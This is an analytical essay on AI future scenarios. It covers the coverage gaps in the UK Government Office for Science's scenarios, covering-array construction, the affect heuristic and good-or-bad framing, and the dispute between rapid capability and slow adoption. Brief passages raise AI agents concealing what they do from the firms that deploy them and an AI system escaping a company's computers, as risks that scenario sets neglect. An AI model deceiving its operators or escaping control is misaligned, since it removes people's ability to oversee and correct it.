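The second British edition has the most useful scores for measuring what a set leaves out. Count 1 and 2 as low, 4 and 5 as high, and 3 as neither. Six factors make 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of high and low, which gives 60 in total. The five scenarios fill 34 of them:

| Combinations filled, out of 4 | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
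|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Distribution** | | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Security** | | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Adoption** | | | | 3 | 2 |
| **Displacement** | | | | | 2 |

No pair of factors appears in all four combinations of values. Of the 26 missing combinations, 20 are missing because four values each appear in only one scenario: high capability in Take-Off, wide distribution in Open Frontier, low adoption in Slow Burn, and high cooperation in Augmented Growth. Such a value can be combined with only one value of each other factor. For example, no scenario combines wide distribution with high security, because security is low in Open Frontier.

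Some of the gaps would matter a lot to a policymaker:

- High capability never appears with low adoption, high security, wide distribution, low displacement or high cooperation.
- Wide distribution never appears with high security, so no scenario has leading AI that is both open to many and well controlled.
- Low displacement never appears with narrow distribution.
- High displacement never appears with high cooperation.
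- Low security never appears with high cooperation, which leaves out international standards that countries agree on but that don't work.

The total depends on how one treats the middle scores. Seven of the 30 scores are 3s. If one is more generous and counts each 3 as both high and low, the five scenarios fill 57 combinations and leave only three gaps: high capability with low adoption, high displacement with high cooperation, and low security with high cooperation. These gaps are the safest findings because they remain however one treats the 3s. The strict count also rises from 34 to 37 if Slow Burn scores 2 for distribution, as it does in an annex.

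In the first edition of the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the scores fill 24 of the 40 combinations that five factors allow, and in the 2026 edition they fill 23 on the corresponding factors. The 2026 scenario Augmented Growth added high cooperation, which the first edition lacked, but the office dropped other combinations when it merged its two scenarios with the most capable AI.

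### How six scenarios could fill every gap

Six scenarios are enough to cover all 60 combinations. Engineers often use a table called a covering array to solve the same problem when software has too many settings to test every combination. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and Naserasr, 2019) gives the general definition. For pairs of factors, a covering array is a table in which, for any two columns, every possible pair of values appears in at least one row. Here the rows are scenarios and the columns are factors.

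*Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) credits Rényi, Katona, and Kleitman and Spencer with completely solving the case of pairs of two-valued factors. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives the formula. *N* scenarios can cover at most as many factors as there are ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ items from *N* − 1, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. Five scenarios can therefore cover up to four factors, the number of ways to choose three items from four, and six can cover up to ten, the number of ways to choose three items from five.

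To build the table, make one scenario low on every factor. Then make each factor high in three of the other five scenarios, using a different three each time:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| B | High | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
| C | High | High | Low | High | High | Low |
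| D | High | Low | High | High | High | High |
| E | Low | High | High | Low | High | Low |
| F | Low | High | Low | High | Low | High |

For any two columns, the six scenarios include all four combinations of high and low. Scenario A is low on both factors. Each factor is high in three of the other five scenarios, and two groups of three drawn from five must overlap, so at least one scenario is high on both. The two groups also differ, so each contains a scenario the other lacks, giving the two mixed combinations. This set fills the three gaps that remained under the generous count: B has high capability with low adoption, D has high displacement with high cooperation, and F has low security with high cooperation.

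Even five scenarios could cover 57 of the 60 combinations if every factor were set to either high or low. One scenario would again be low on every factor, and each of the six factors would be high in a different pair of the other four scenarios. The number of scenarios therefore explains little of the British set's 26 gaps.

But the mathematics doesn't account for what the words mean. In scenario E, AI is weak, people use it only for certain tasks and give it little autonomy, and yet it replaces large numbers of workers. This could perhaps make sense if the losses were concentrated in a few occupations, such as call-centre work, but most planners would probably reject the scenario as incoherent. That is a good reason to leave a combination empty, and there may be others. The Government Office for Science, for instance, expects the market for the most capable AI to remain highly concentrated,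 which is a reason to give wide distribution only one scenario. An empty combination is therefore a fault only if the people who built the set can't give a good reason for it.

The set can exclude an incoherent combination without losing any others. If E has high adoption instead of low, and B has wide distribution instead of narrow, the six scenarios fill every combination except low adoption with high displacement. B then describes safe, very capable AI that many developers offer at prices everyone can afford, but that people still use sparingly.

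CFG could have used the same method on its nine factors. They form 36 pairs, with 144 combinations of values. Six stories could cover all of these if every combination were coherent, and CFG wrote ten. Its stated exclusions rule out only three of the combinations outright, and a fourth exclusion involves three factors. Covering every pair doesn't guarantee covering every group of three. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* includes a 12-row table that covers all groups of three for 11 factors, so covering groups of three takes about twice as many stories as covering pairs.

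How far one can trust advice meant to work in every scenario also depends on what the scenarios cover. The appliedAI Institute marks 20 of its 33 proposed measures "No regret", meaning worth doing under any of its projections. The World Economic Forum lists nine such strategies for companies, including investment in "agentic workflows", in which AI systems carry out tasks with little supervision. Neither set of scenarios varies whether AI systems stay under control. A company that follows this advice and hands its purchasing to AI agents has tested the decision against fast progress, slow progress and unskilled staff, but not against agents that conceal what they are doing.

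### What the counts can't settle

The 19 sets are a selection of mostly detailed and widely discussed work, so the third that fit the complaint are not a basis for estimating the share in all writing about AI. The complaint might well fit a much larger share of brief opinion pieces and films, and it probably fits a smaller share of computing research. Of the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, ten were mainly attempts to anticipate threats and risks, while 22 used scenarios to find out what the people affected by a technology needed and valued.

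All 19 also come from Europe, North America or international bodies based there. None comes from the Chinese government, a central bank or an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and these institutions might choose entirely different factors. Two projects in the review by Barnett and colleagues started from different questions. In one, researchers walked through communities in north-western Namibia and south-western Angola with ovaHimba residents, who discussed which green energy technology would help them. The other worked with Imazighen people in remote parts of Morocco on technology to reduce the harm that illiteracy does. Neither focused mainly on who builds the most capable AI, a question that takes up much of the European and American scenarios.

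The coding is also a matter of judgement, especially for sets without scores. Another reader might decide that RAND's two scenarios of American success differ mainly in adoption, or that displacement in the Forum's jobs grid doesn't simply follow the speed of progress. Even the British scores are rough summaries of several pages of narrative. The office also warns that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each.

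A combination missing from the scores can still appear in the text. Each British scenario ends with a short outlook to 2040, and together these outlooks touch on all three of the persistent gaps. After Slow Burn, a sudden breakthrough could catch organisations unprepared, so that very capable AI would exist in a country that had barely adopted it. After Augmented Growth, the reasons for keeping people involved in most tasks could weaken, causing lasting unemployment despite the international standards. Dangerous systems could also spread because countries fail to enforce those standards. But the outlooks give each possibility only a few sentences, and a department that tests its policies against the 2030 scenarios will not encounter any of them.

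## Why the good-or-bad framing persists

About a third of the 19 sets divide futures mainly into good and bad, and readers often divide the rest the same way. One psychological explanation is that people judge a technology by how much they like it. Other proposed explanations are the wording of surveys, familiar stories about AI, and advocates who find that contrasting two futures helps their case. Experiments support the psychological explanation best, although it applies more to readers of scenarios than to writers.

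### Liking, risk and benefit

A technology's risks and benefits are separate, and in practice they probably tend to rise together, since societies usually ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. But Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. People judge how risky something is by their overall feeling about it, which is quicker than weighing the evidence.

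The 1994 study couldn't rule out a more deliberate process, in which people weigh risks against benefits and report the balance whether they are asked about risk or benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to separate the two explanations in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars and chemical plants. About half had to give each rating within 5.2 seconds, because people should rely more on feeling when hurried if it is a shortcut.

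Time pressure strengthened the inverse link between students' ratings of risk and benefit to some extent. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher risk ratings always went with lower benefit ratings, and 0 would mean no link. When the researchers correlated the ratings across students for each item, the average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. But when they correlated each student's own ratings across the items, the averages were much closer, at −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The time pressure was also mild, with hurried students spending about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating and the others about 5.5.

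The second experiment is more convincing because it shows cause and effect. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 American students to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students then read a short text on each, covering either its risks or its benefits, and rated everything again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. The average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

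This pattern was less consistent in individuals than in the averages. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and stayed the same in the rest.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the US and the UK. The effect held for three of the four kinds of text:

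| What the text described | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Information about a technology's risks had larger effects than information about its benefits. People who learned that a technology was less useful than they had thought did not conclude that it was dangerous. If this result carries over to AI, someone who reads only Amodei's essay on the dangers may also think less of the benefits.

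The replication confirms the link between the two ratings but does not show that feelings cause it. Efendic and colleagues point out that some people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. That would still help explain the good-or-bad framing of AI futures, but more as a habit of language than of emotion.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a survey by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), reported in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*. They showed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts statements about what AI might do or become in the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Participants rated how likely, risky, useful and positive each development was. The correlation between ratings of risk and benefit was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for the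 experts.

Some of this link may come from the study's design. Each person saw a random 15 of the 71 statements, so someone who got more of the alarming ones would report more risk and less benefit even without using a mental shortcut. But the experts also saw a random selection, so this probably doesn't explain why the correlation was twice as strong among the public. The experts were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and published email addresses, and most worked in Germany.

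Scenario writers resemble the experts more than the public, and they work for months instead of five seconds, so the affect heuristic should influence them less. It better explains what happens afterwards, when busy readers have to remember five scenarios with six scores each. A reader who relies on feeling will find it natural for a technology to be useful and safe, or useless and dangerous. Feeling is therefore a poor guide to the most capable AI, which may well be both very useful and very dangerous.

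Another of the survey's findings is more encouraging for people who build scenarios on neutral axes. Among the public, how likely people thought the developments were had almost no correlation (0.04) with whether they thought them positive. Ordinary readers can evidently expect AI to do a great deal without assuming that this is good. Among the experts the correlation was 0.39, so those who expected more also tended to be more favourable. A workshop that draws only on such experts could end up pairing fast progress with good results, though the bleak British scenario Take-Off shows that this isn't inevitable.

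### What surveys ask

Surveys about AI often ask people to judge whether it is good or bad. Brauner and colleagues asked the public and experts whether each development would be positive or negative. They found that ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for 82% of the variation in the public's overall judgments and 55% in the experts'. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and three times as much for the experts.

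A single verdict hides a lot. The public's answers fit the formula

verdict = 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk − 3.6,

where every rating runs from −100 to 100. Suppose one person rates AI as very useful (60) and very risky (80), and another finds it slightly useful (20) and neither safe nor risky (2). The formula gives both a verdict of about 10. The first might want strict controls on a technology worth having, while the second has little reason to care, and a pollster who asked only for the verdict would count them as the same mildly favourable opinion.

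Researchers can avoid this by asking about risks and benefits separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, does so because the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". This is a clear improvement, but each question still contains a judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), 1,850 people said how far they agreed with five statements about benefits and five about risks. The two lists cover much the same ground, so they can be set side by side with a third kind of question that contains no judgement:

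| Subject | As a benefit | As a risk | As a structural question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | AI brings strong growth | AI displaces many workers | What share of today's office tasks will AI do in ten years? |
| **Elections** | Parties communicate better with voters | Parties manipulate voters better | What share of parties' messages to voters will AI write? |
| **Armed forces** | AI strengthens national defence | AI escalates a conflict by accident | Which weapons will be able to fire without a person's approval? |
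| **Government** | AI helps governments plan and handle crises | People lose control as AI takes over decisions | Which decisions about benefits and taxes will officials leave to AI? |
| **Survival** | AI helps humanity to meet existential threats | Unchecked AI development becomes such a threat | How many countries will inspect companies that build the most capable AI? |

The row on elections shows the problem most clearly. One voter may see good communication where another sees manipulation, so a supporter and an opponent of the governing party could watch the same campaign and give opposite answers. They could still agree on how much of the campaign AI had written. A pollster could then ask whether they would welcome that amount, which would separate disagreements about what will happen from disagreements about whether people want it.

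Specialists get similar questions. In a 2016 survey that Brauner and colleagues discuss, Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts to assess the arrival of superintelligence, with options that included "bad" and "extremely bad". An expert who feared a dictatorship and one who feared an uncontrolled machine could both choose "extremely bad", even though the one worried about dictatorship might want several companies to share the lead and the other might want as few as possible.

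Wording of this kind preserves the good-or-bad framing in the data that policymakers receive. It is unclear whether it also causes people to think that way. Pollsters may ask whether AI is good or bad because the public already talks about it in those terms, and neither of the two studies with separate questions was designed to test whether the wording influences people's thinking.

The UK Government Office for Science instead asked people about whole scenarios. It commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the five scenarios in its first edition with members of the public, covering their risks, opportunities and plausibility. Participants found the risks easy to imagine but the main opportunities harder to grasp and value. They agreed that safety mattered more than what AI could do, and held government and regulators responsible for safe use and for protecting jobs.

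This fits the larger effects of risk information in the replication, but it is weak evidence. The office said the exercise was smaller and quicker than ideal, and experts told it that decisions about AI safety would need large-scale public discussion. The five scenarios that participants discussed also included no favourable futures, because the office had removed them all. Participants might have found the opportunities easier to imagine if one scenario had shown most of them coming true. And if dangers are easier to picture, that would explain a surplus of gloomy scenarios better than the habit of pairing a gloomy one with a bright one.

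### Hopes, fears and manifestos

The habit of pairing has a longer history in stories. In 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal identified four optimistic and four pessimistic themes in British narratives about AI. According to Brauner and colleagues, the narratives often evoke anxiety, and benefits outweigh risks in only two of them, including the hope that AI will make life easier. Cave and Dihal match each hope with a fear, such as ease with obsolescence, or dominance with a machine uprising.

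These pairs are informative because the two halves often describe the same facts. In both ease and obsolescence, machines do the work. They differ largely in whether people without jobs still have an income and something they want to do. Aaronson and Barak's Futurama and AI-Dystopia are nearly such a pair, and asking who receives the gains also produced the better grid for them.

Stories could plausibly have taught scenario writers to think in pairs, but this is hard to show. Studies of the press don't settle the question either. Brauner and colleagues summarise several, with different results. Fast and Horvitz found that three decades of coverage in The New York Times were more positive than negative. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that newspaper headlines became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT. Moriniello and colleagues found that both positive and negative feeling intensified in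 WIRED. Only the WIRED finding looks like a press dividing into two camps, and it covers one magazine. All three studies measured the tone of articles, not whether journalists sort commentators into optimists and pessimists.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked instead at what the commentators write. They chose one text from each of three groups:

| Text | Future it warns of or promises | What the outcome depends on |
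|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction | AI more intelligent than people wipes them out | An international "off switch" that can halt development |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Growth and abundance without a clear limit | Free markets, with regulators out of the way |
| *Research Philosophy*, by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms | AI deepens existing inequality | Communities that shape technology or refuse it |

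Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the three texts on four points: the future they envisage, who wins and loses, the role of science and technology, and how much people can still change. The texts differ on nearly everything, including who ought to hold power. But in all three, the future is more or less fixed unless people make the one radical change the writer recommends.

This finding is more about a storyline than about whether the future is judged good or bad. Two of the texts fit the labels "pessimistic" and "optimistic" well. The third fits them badly because DAIR's main concern is who designs technology and for whom, which is a structural factor. DAIR wants the people a research project affects to help define the problem and to be paid for their work.

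The evidence is also narrow. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that three texts can't represent three movements, and one would expect manifestos to present a single decisive choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev are also too quick to call all three texts deterministic. "AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist" is a conditional claim, and anyone who argues for a policy has to make a claim of that form. Such a claim becomes a problem when the writer treats every other influence as negligible.

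Two studies show how much the type of document affects the way people frame AI. Bareis and Katzenbach read policy documents from China, the US, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used the uncertainty around it to argue for leadership and intervention. Bakiner read 302 responses from organisations to the draft of the EU's AI Act. These organisations were commenting on a specific law, and their disagreements went well beyond hope and fear to what AI is, how far law can steer technology and how much it should try. People seem quite able to discuss AI in structural terms when they are asked a structural question.

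Oldenburg and Papyshev also believe that such stories are entering policy. One of their examples is the 2023 US executive order, which used 10^26 computing operations as a trigger for regulation and so treated more computing power as more dangerous. But they say they don't know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviews to find out. A simpler explanation for the threshold is that computing power is easy to measure.

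### Why a pair of futures suits an advocate

Advocates have a practical reason to offer exactly two futures, because if one decision separates them, that decision appears to be worth the whole difference between them. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 work this way.

A little arithmetic shows what this leaves out. Let *G* be the value of the good future and *B* the value of the bad one. Suppose that the good future has a probability of *p* without the policy and *q* with it. The policy is then worth

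(*q* − *p*) × (*G* − *B*),

before counting its costs. A pair of scenarios in which the policy always works and its absence always fails sets *q* to 1 and *p* to 0, so the first bracket disappears and the policy gets credit for the full difference. If tighter chip controls in fact raised the chance of a long American lead from 40% to 55%, they would be worth only 15% of it. That could still be a great deal. But a critic who doubts the policy is usually disputing the first bracket, while the scenarios mostly illustrate the second.

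It is less clear that paired scenarios persuade anyone. The experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives show that a one-sided text can shift opinions by up to a point out of ten, including opinions on matters it doesn't mention. But they measured only the immediate effect, and on ratings rather than support for a policy. A closer test is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment on 2,142 Americans that presents AI's effect on the environment as either positive or negative and measures beliefs, policy preferences and intended actions. It still tests the two descriptions separately, whereas an advocate's pair shows the reader both and attaches a decision to them.

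A direct test would be easy to run. One group could read Anthropic's two scenarios, and another could read the same two plus the missing pair, in which the controls fail or America pulls ahead without them. If support for tighter controls were clearly lower in the second group, the choice of scenarios would explain some of the support in the first. If support were the same, critics of such pairs, including Ding, would have less reason for concern. Until someone runs a test like this, it is reasonable to guess that advocates use a pair because they expect it to persuade readers, but that effect has not been established.

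### The case for judging futures good or bad

One reasonable argument for the good-or-bad framing is that nobody can choose a policy without values. A minister who knows that one future has five AI companies and another has two still has to decide which to aim for, and facts about what works can't settle that alone. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who want governments to rely more on observed results, concede that this approach could tolerate a discriminatory AI system because it was efficient. They offer the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a model for avoiding this. Lawmakers first decided to treat privacy as a fundamental right, then used evidence to pursue it, adding practical duties such as reporting data breaches.

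The case is even stronger for disasters. Human extinction would be terrible whether one company caused it or a hundred did, and the formula above shows why it deserves special attention. If *B* is catastrophically low, a policy that improves the odds by one percentage point may be worth more than one that guarantees a mild improvement. A planner who can include only five scenarios has good reason to make one of them an unlikely disaster, and to give it more thought than a likelier future in which little goes wrong.

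Some disasters also leave no chance to try again. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather governments tried policies on a small scale and corrected them, as South Korea did when it introduced testing and contact tracing early in the Covid-19 pandemic and kept adjusting them. They compare AI to nuclear power, where regulators updated the rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But they admit that the comparison may not hold, because a society that has lost control of a powerful AI system may be unable to change anything afterwards. This supports MIRI's urgency more than their criticism allows, because a story in which everything depends on a single decision may be accurate when one mistake would be final.

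Neutral axes also have a moral weakness. Informed people may disagree about which end is better overall, but an overall judgement can hide a great deal of harm to particular groups. Two economists might differ on whether a country gains from rapid adoption while agreeing that it would ruin most of the country's translators. The OECD's capability scale leaves out jobs, so someone who expects to be unemployed would think that a planner who praised it for avoiding value judgements had missed the main point. DAIR makes a similar objection to technology that researchers describe as neutral. Its practice of involving the people affected would help here, because they are the most likely to notice when a set of factors leaves them out.

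These are all good reasons to judge outcomes, but scenarios don't have to be built from those judgements. In the formula, values determine *G* and *B*, while *p* and *q* depend on structural factors: who controls the technology, how fast it spreads, whether countries cooperate and what a given law would change. An axis from good to bad provides *G* and *B* but leaves the reader to guess *p* and *q*. A government that wants to avoid extinction above all else needs to understand these factors even more than others do, because it has to know whether having fewer developers would make the disaster less likely or only change who might cause it.

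Planners can write scenarios first and judge them afterwards. A planner might ask what the British scenario Open Frontier, in which anyone can download and modify capable models, would mean for particular people. A small manufacturer gets cheap software adapted to its needs. A hospital gets the same benefit but also faces a higher risk of a cyber-attack that closes its operating theatres. A clerk may lose a job. Even if the planner decides that the danger to patients outweighs everything else, they can still see that it comes from attackers outpacing defenders. That suggests spending money on the hospital's defences before restricting the manufacturer's software.

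## Rapid progress with slow adoption

Most scenario sets leave out a future in which AI improves very quickly but most organisations take years to make much use of it, even though this future is already partly visible. The second British edition has no such scenario because it assumes that people use AI more as it becomes more capable. CFG dropped uptake from its list because it expected other factors to determine uptake.

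### What people do with AI in late 2026

AI now solves mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

Offices have changed much less. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25% of American business establishments use AI, 2.3 points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. According to *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a Gallup article (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since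 they began using AI at work. Most reported no change in how much they collaborate or in their mental effort.

In a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, eight in ten respondents who use AI said it had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their company's profits, the same share as in 2025 (reported by ZDNet Korea, 2026). Workers may be gaining time that their employers haven't yet found a way to use. They may also be overestimating the gain. In METR's randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had actually slowed them down.

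### Why use lags behind ability

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They compare it to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. New methods such as language models first have to become useful products. Then individuals have to learn to use them, and finally organisations, laws and social norms have to adapt. Because each stage has its own speed limit, they think their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

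Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

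Ding found similarly long delays for more than ten general-purpose technologies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He concludes that the countries that gained most from past technological revolutions were those that spread a technology widely, whether or not they had pioneered it.

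In ChinAI, Ding gives the recent example of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their job changed from programming to setting goals for AI agents and checking what the agents did. Even this team of three specialists had to reorganise its work, so a hospital with 5,000 staff will probably need years to do the same.

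History is an imperfect guide, because an electric motor had to be built, delivered and wired in, while a new model is available to every office with an internet connection on the same day. But several obstacles to adoption are unrelated to delivery. Narayanan and Kapoor describe some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, and *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of people who work in critical infrastructure, describe others.

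| Obstacle | Example | Would a more capable model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliability** | An AI tool works in tests and fails in hospitals | Largely, though hospitals would still need time to check |
| **Liability** | Patients can sue a doctor who follows bad advice from AI | Partly, since mistakes would be rarer but someone would still have to answer for them |
| **Reorganising work** | Nobody has written down much of what an experienced team knows | Partly, if the AI can learn on the job |
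| **Regulation** | Infrastructure operators plan their spending in cycles of four or five years | No |
| **Cost** | Small firms lack the computing power and the money to connect AI to their systems | Not necessarily, as the best models can cost more to run |
| **Trust** | People resist self-driving cars | Slowly, as a safety record builds up |

The failure in the first row occurred in a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A much better model might never make this mistake, but it would still face the other five obstacles, so capability alone is a poor basis for predicting adoption.

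### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The AI 2027 team replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay published by the AI Futures Project. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious organisations, and that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. A hospital might spend years approving a sepsis tool while its doctors quietly ask ChatGPT for advice. The essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

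Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors very differently. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing their notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides disagree even about how much doctors already use AI, though differences in the questions and samples probably explain much of the gap.

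*From Frontier to Shadow AI* suggests that each side describes part of what happens in the same workplace. Staff at infrastructure companies use AI that their employers haven't approved, because they want to work faster and the budget cycle is delaying the official product. One interviewee expected to end people's private subscriptions once the company had bought Microsoft's Copilot. Individuals can therefore get round an institution, as the AI Futures Project claims, but an engineer with a private subscription can't redesign the control room or change who is responsible when something goes wrong. David's history suggests that the large gains come from changes like these.

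Future AI systems might also help remove the obstacles to adoption. A sufficiently capable system could learn how a particular office works, as a new colleague does, and then write the instructions and train the staff. This seems plausible for reorganising work but less so for regulation, at least in the near term, because a drug regulator that requires a two-year trial will wait two years however capable the applicant's AI is.

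A different reply from the AI Futures Project doesn't depend on wide adoption. In AI 2027, the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and use their newest models as soon as they can. If AI automates AI research, capability could rise enormously while the average accountant's work stays the same. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, which supports the claim that adoption inside the companies is fast.

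Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI systems can't get past obstacles in the outside world by improving their own design. They also say that both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. This is convincing for benefits, since a medical model can't help patients until someone uses it, but less convincing for risks, because a system that escaped from a company's computers could do damage before any customer adopted it. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

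### Three disputes that people run together

Sarma and colleagues help to sort this argument out by splitting disagreements about AGI into three:

- Capability: can developers build AGI by scaling up present methods, or do they need new ones?
- Diffusion: once AGI exists, how fast will it change the economy and society?
- Takeoff: once AI reaches human level at important mental tasks, how fast will it go beyond that?

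Answering one question doesn't commit a person to an answer on the others. The RAND review's "economic skeptics" may expect AGI soon but think it will transform the economy only in the 2040s or later. Narayanan and Kapoor's work informs this position. The review uses AI 2027 as its example of the view that capability will rise quickly.

The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence of capability but almost no evidence of diffusion. Business surveys are relevant to diffusion but hard to interpret. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a general-purpose technology brings little measurable gain at first because firms are investing in new skills and ways of working, and the gains come later. McKinsey's flat 37% could be the bottom of such a curve or a sign that the gains will stay small. Sarma and colleagues think this dispute, unlike the other two, may be difficult to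 settle bit by bit.

In November 2025, three of the AI 2027 co-authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do virtually everything that the best people can do. Industries would hand over tasks gradually, as they became convinced that AI was reliable and built the systems around it. Both sides also agreed that if developers produced AI that capable and people deployed it within ten years, the result would not be normal. They disagreed about whether that would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think such an AI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would need long experience of the real world.

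Both sides, though known for disagreeing about AI, also expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own. Their expectation of gradual adoption has been about right so far, and people still do most jobs. But both sides underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, and their forecast about science failed within a year, at least if mathematics counts as science.

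### Are the models worse at real work than they look?

The gap between what AI can do and how much firms use it might be smaller than it looks. If AI does very well on tests but is mediocre at actual jobs, firms are holding off because it doesn't yet work well enough, not because they are slow to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* itself makes a version of this argument. OpenAI's older model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests legal knowledge, which language models recall well, rather than the skills of a practising lawyer. The work that matters most in a profession is also the hardest to test. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, whereas lawyers can reasonably disagree about how to draft a court filing. When researchers test AI with professionals in realistic conditions, they generally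 find that it helps only modestly. This evidence dates from early 2025 or earlier, so it is a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

*Harder Than the Task* (2026) suggests that the gap might last as models improve, because technical ability is separate from the ability to work within an organisation and can improve without it. Unlike a maths problem, work in an organisation involves knowledge scattered among colleagues, decisions that only some people have the authority to make, and departments that want different things.

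Comparing organisations that can buy the same models helps tell the two readings apart. If weak models were the whole explanation, organisations doing similar work should use AI to a similar extent. In McKinsey's survey report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Large companies have more tasks on which to try agents, which explains some of the difference, but small companies could buy the same models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists technical expertise among the things small firms lack. The unofficial use of AI at infrastructure companies also suggests that it is good enough for many tasks that employers haven't approved.

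The tests with professionals support the other reading. Participants already had the AI and were using it, so a slow approval process or a tight budget can't explain why the benefits were modest. Both readings are therefore partly right, to degrees that vary by job. Scenario writers may need to measure "capability" on two axes, performance on well-defined problems and performance in a working team. Progress on the first has been rapid. If the second catches up, how fast firms adopt AI will depend on the remaining obstacles.

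More than a billion people use AI, which seems a strange thing to call slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it matters how long people use AI and what for. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second range by the first shows that the estimate assumes a 25% gain in each hour of use:

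productivity gain = share of hours × gain per hour = 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%.

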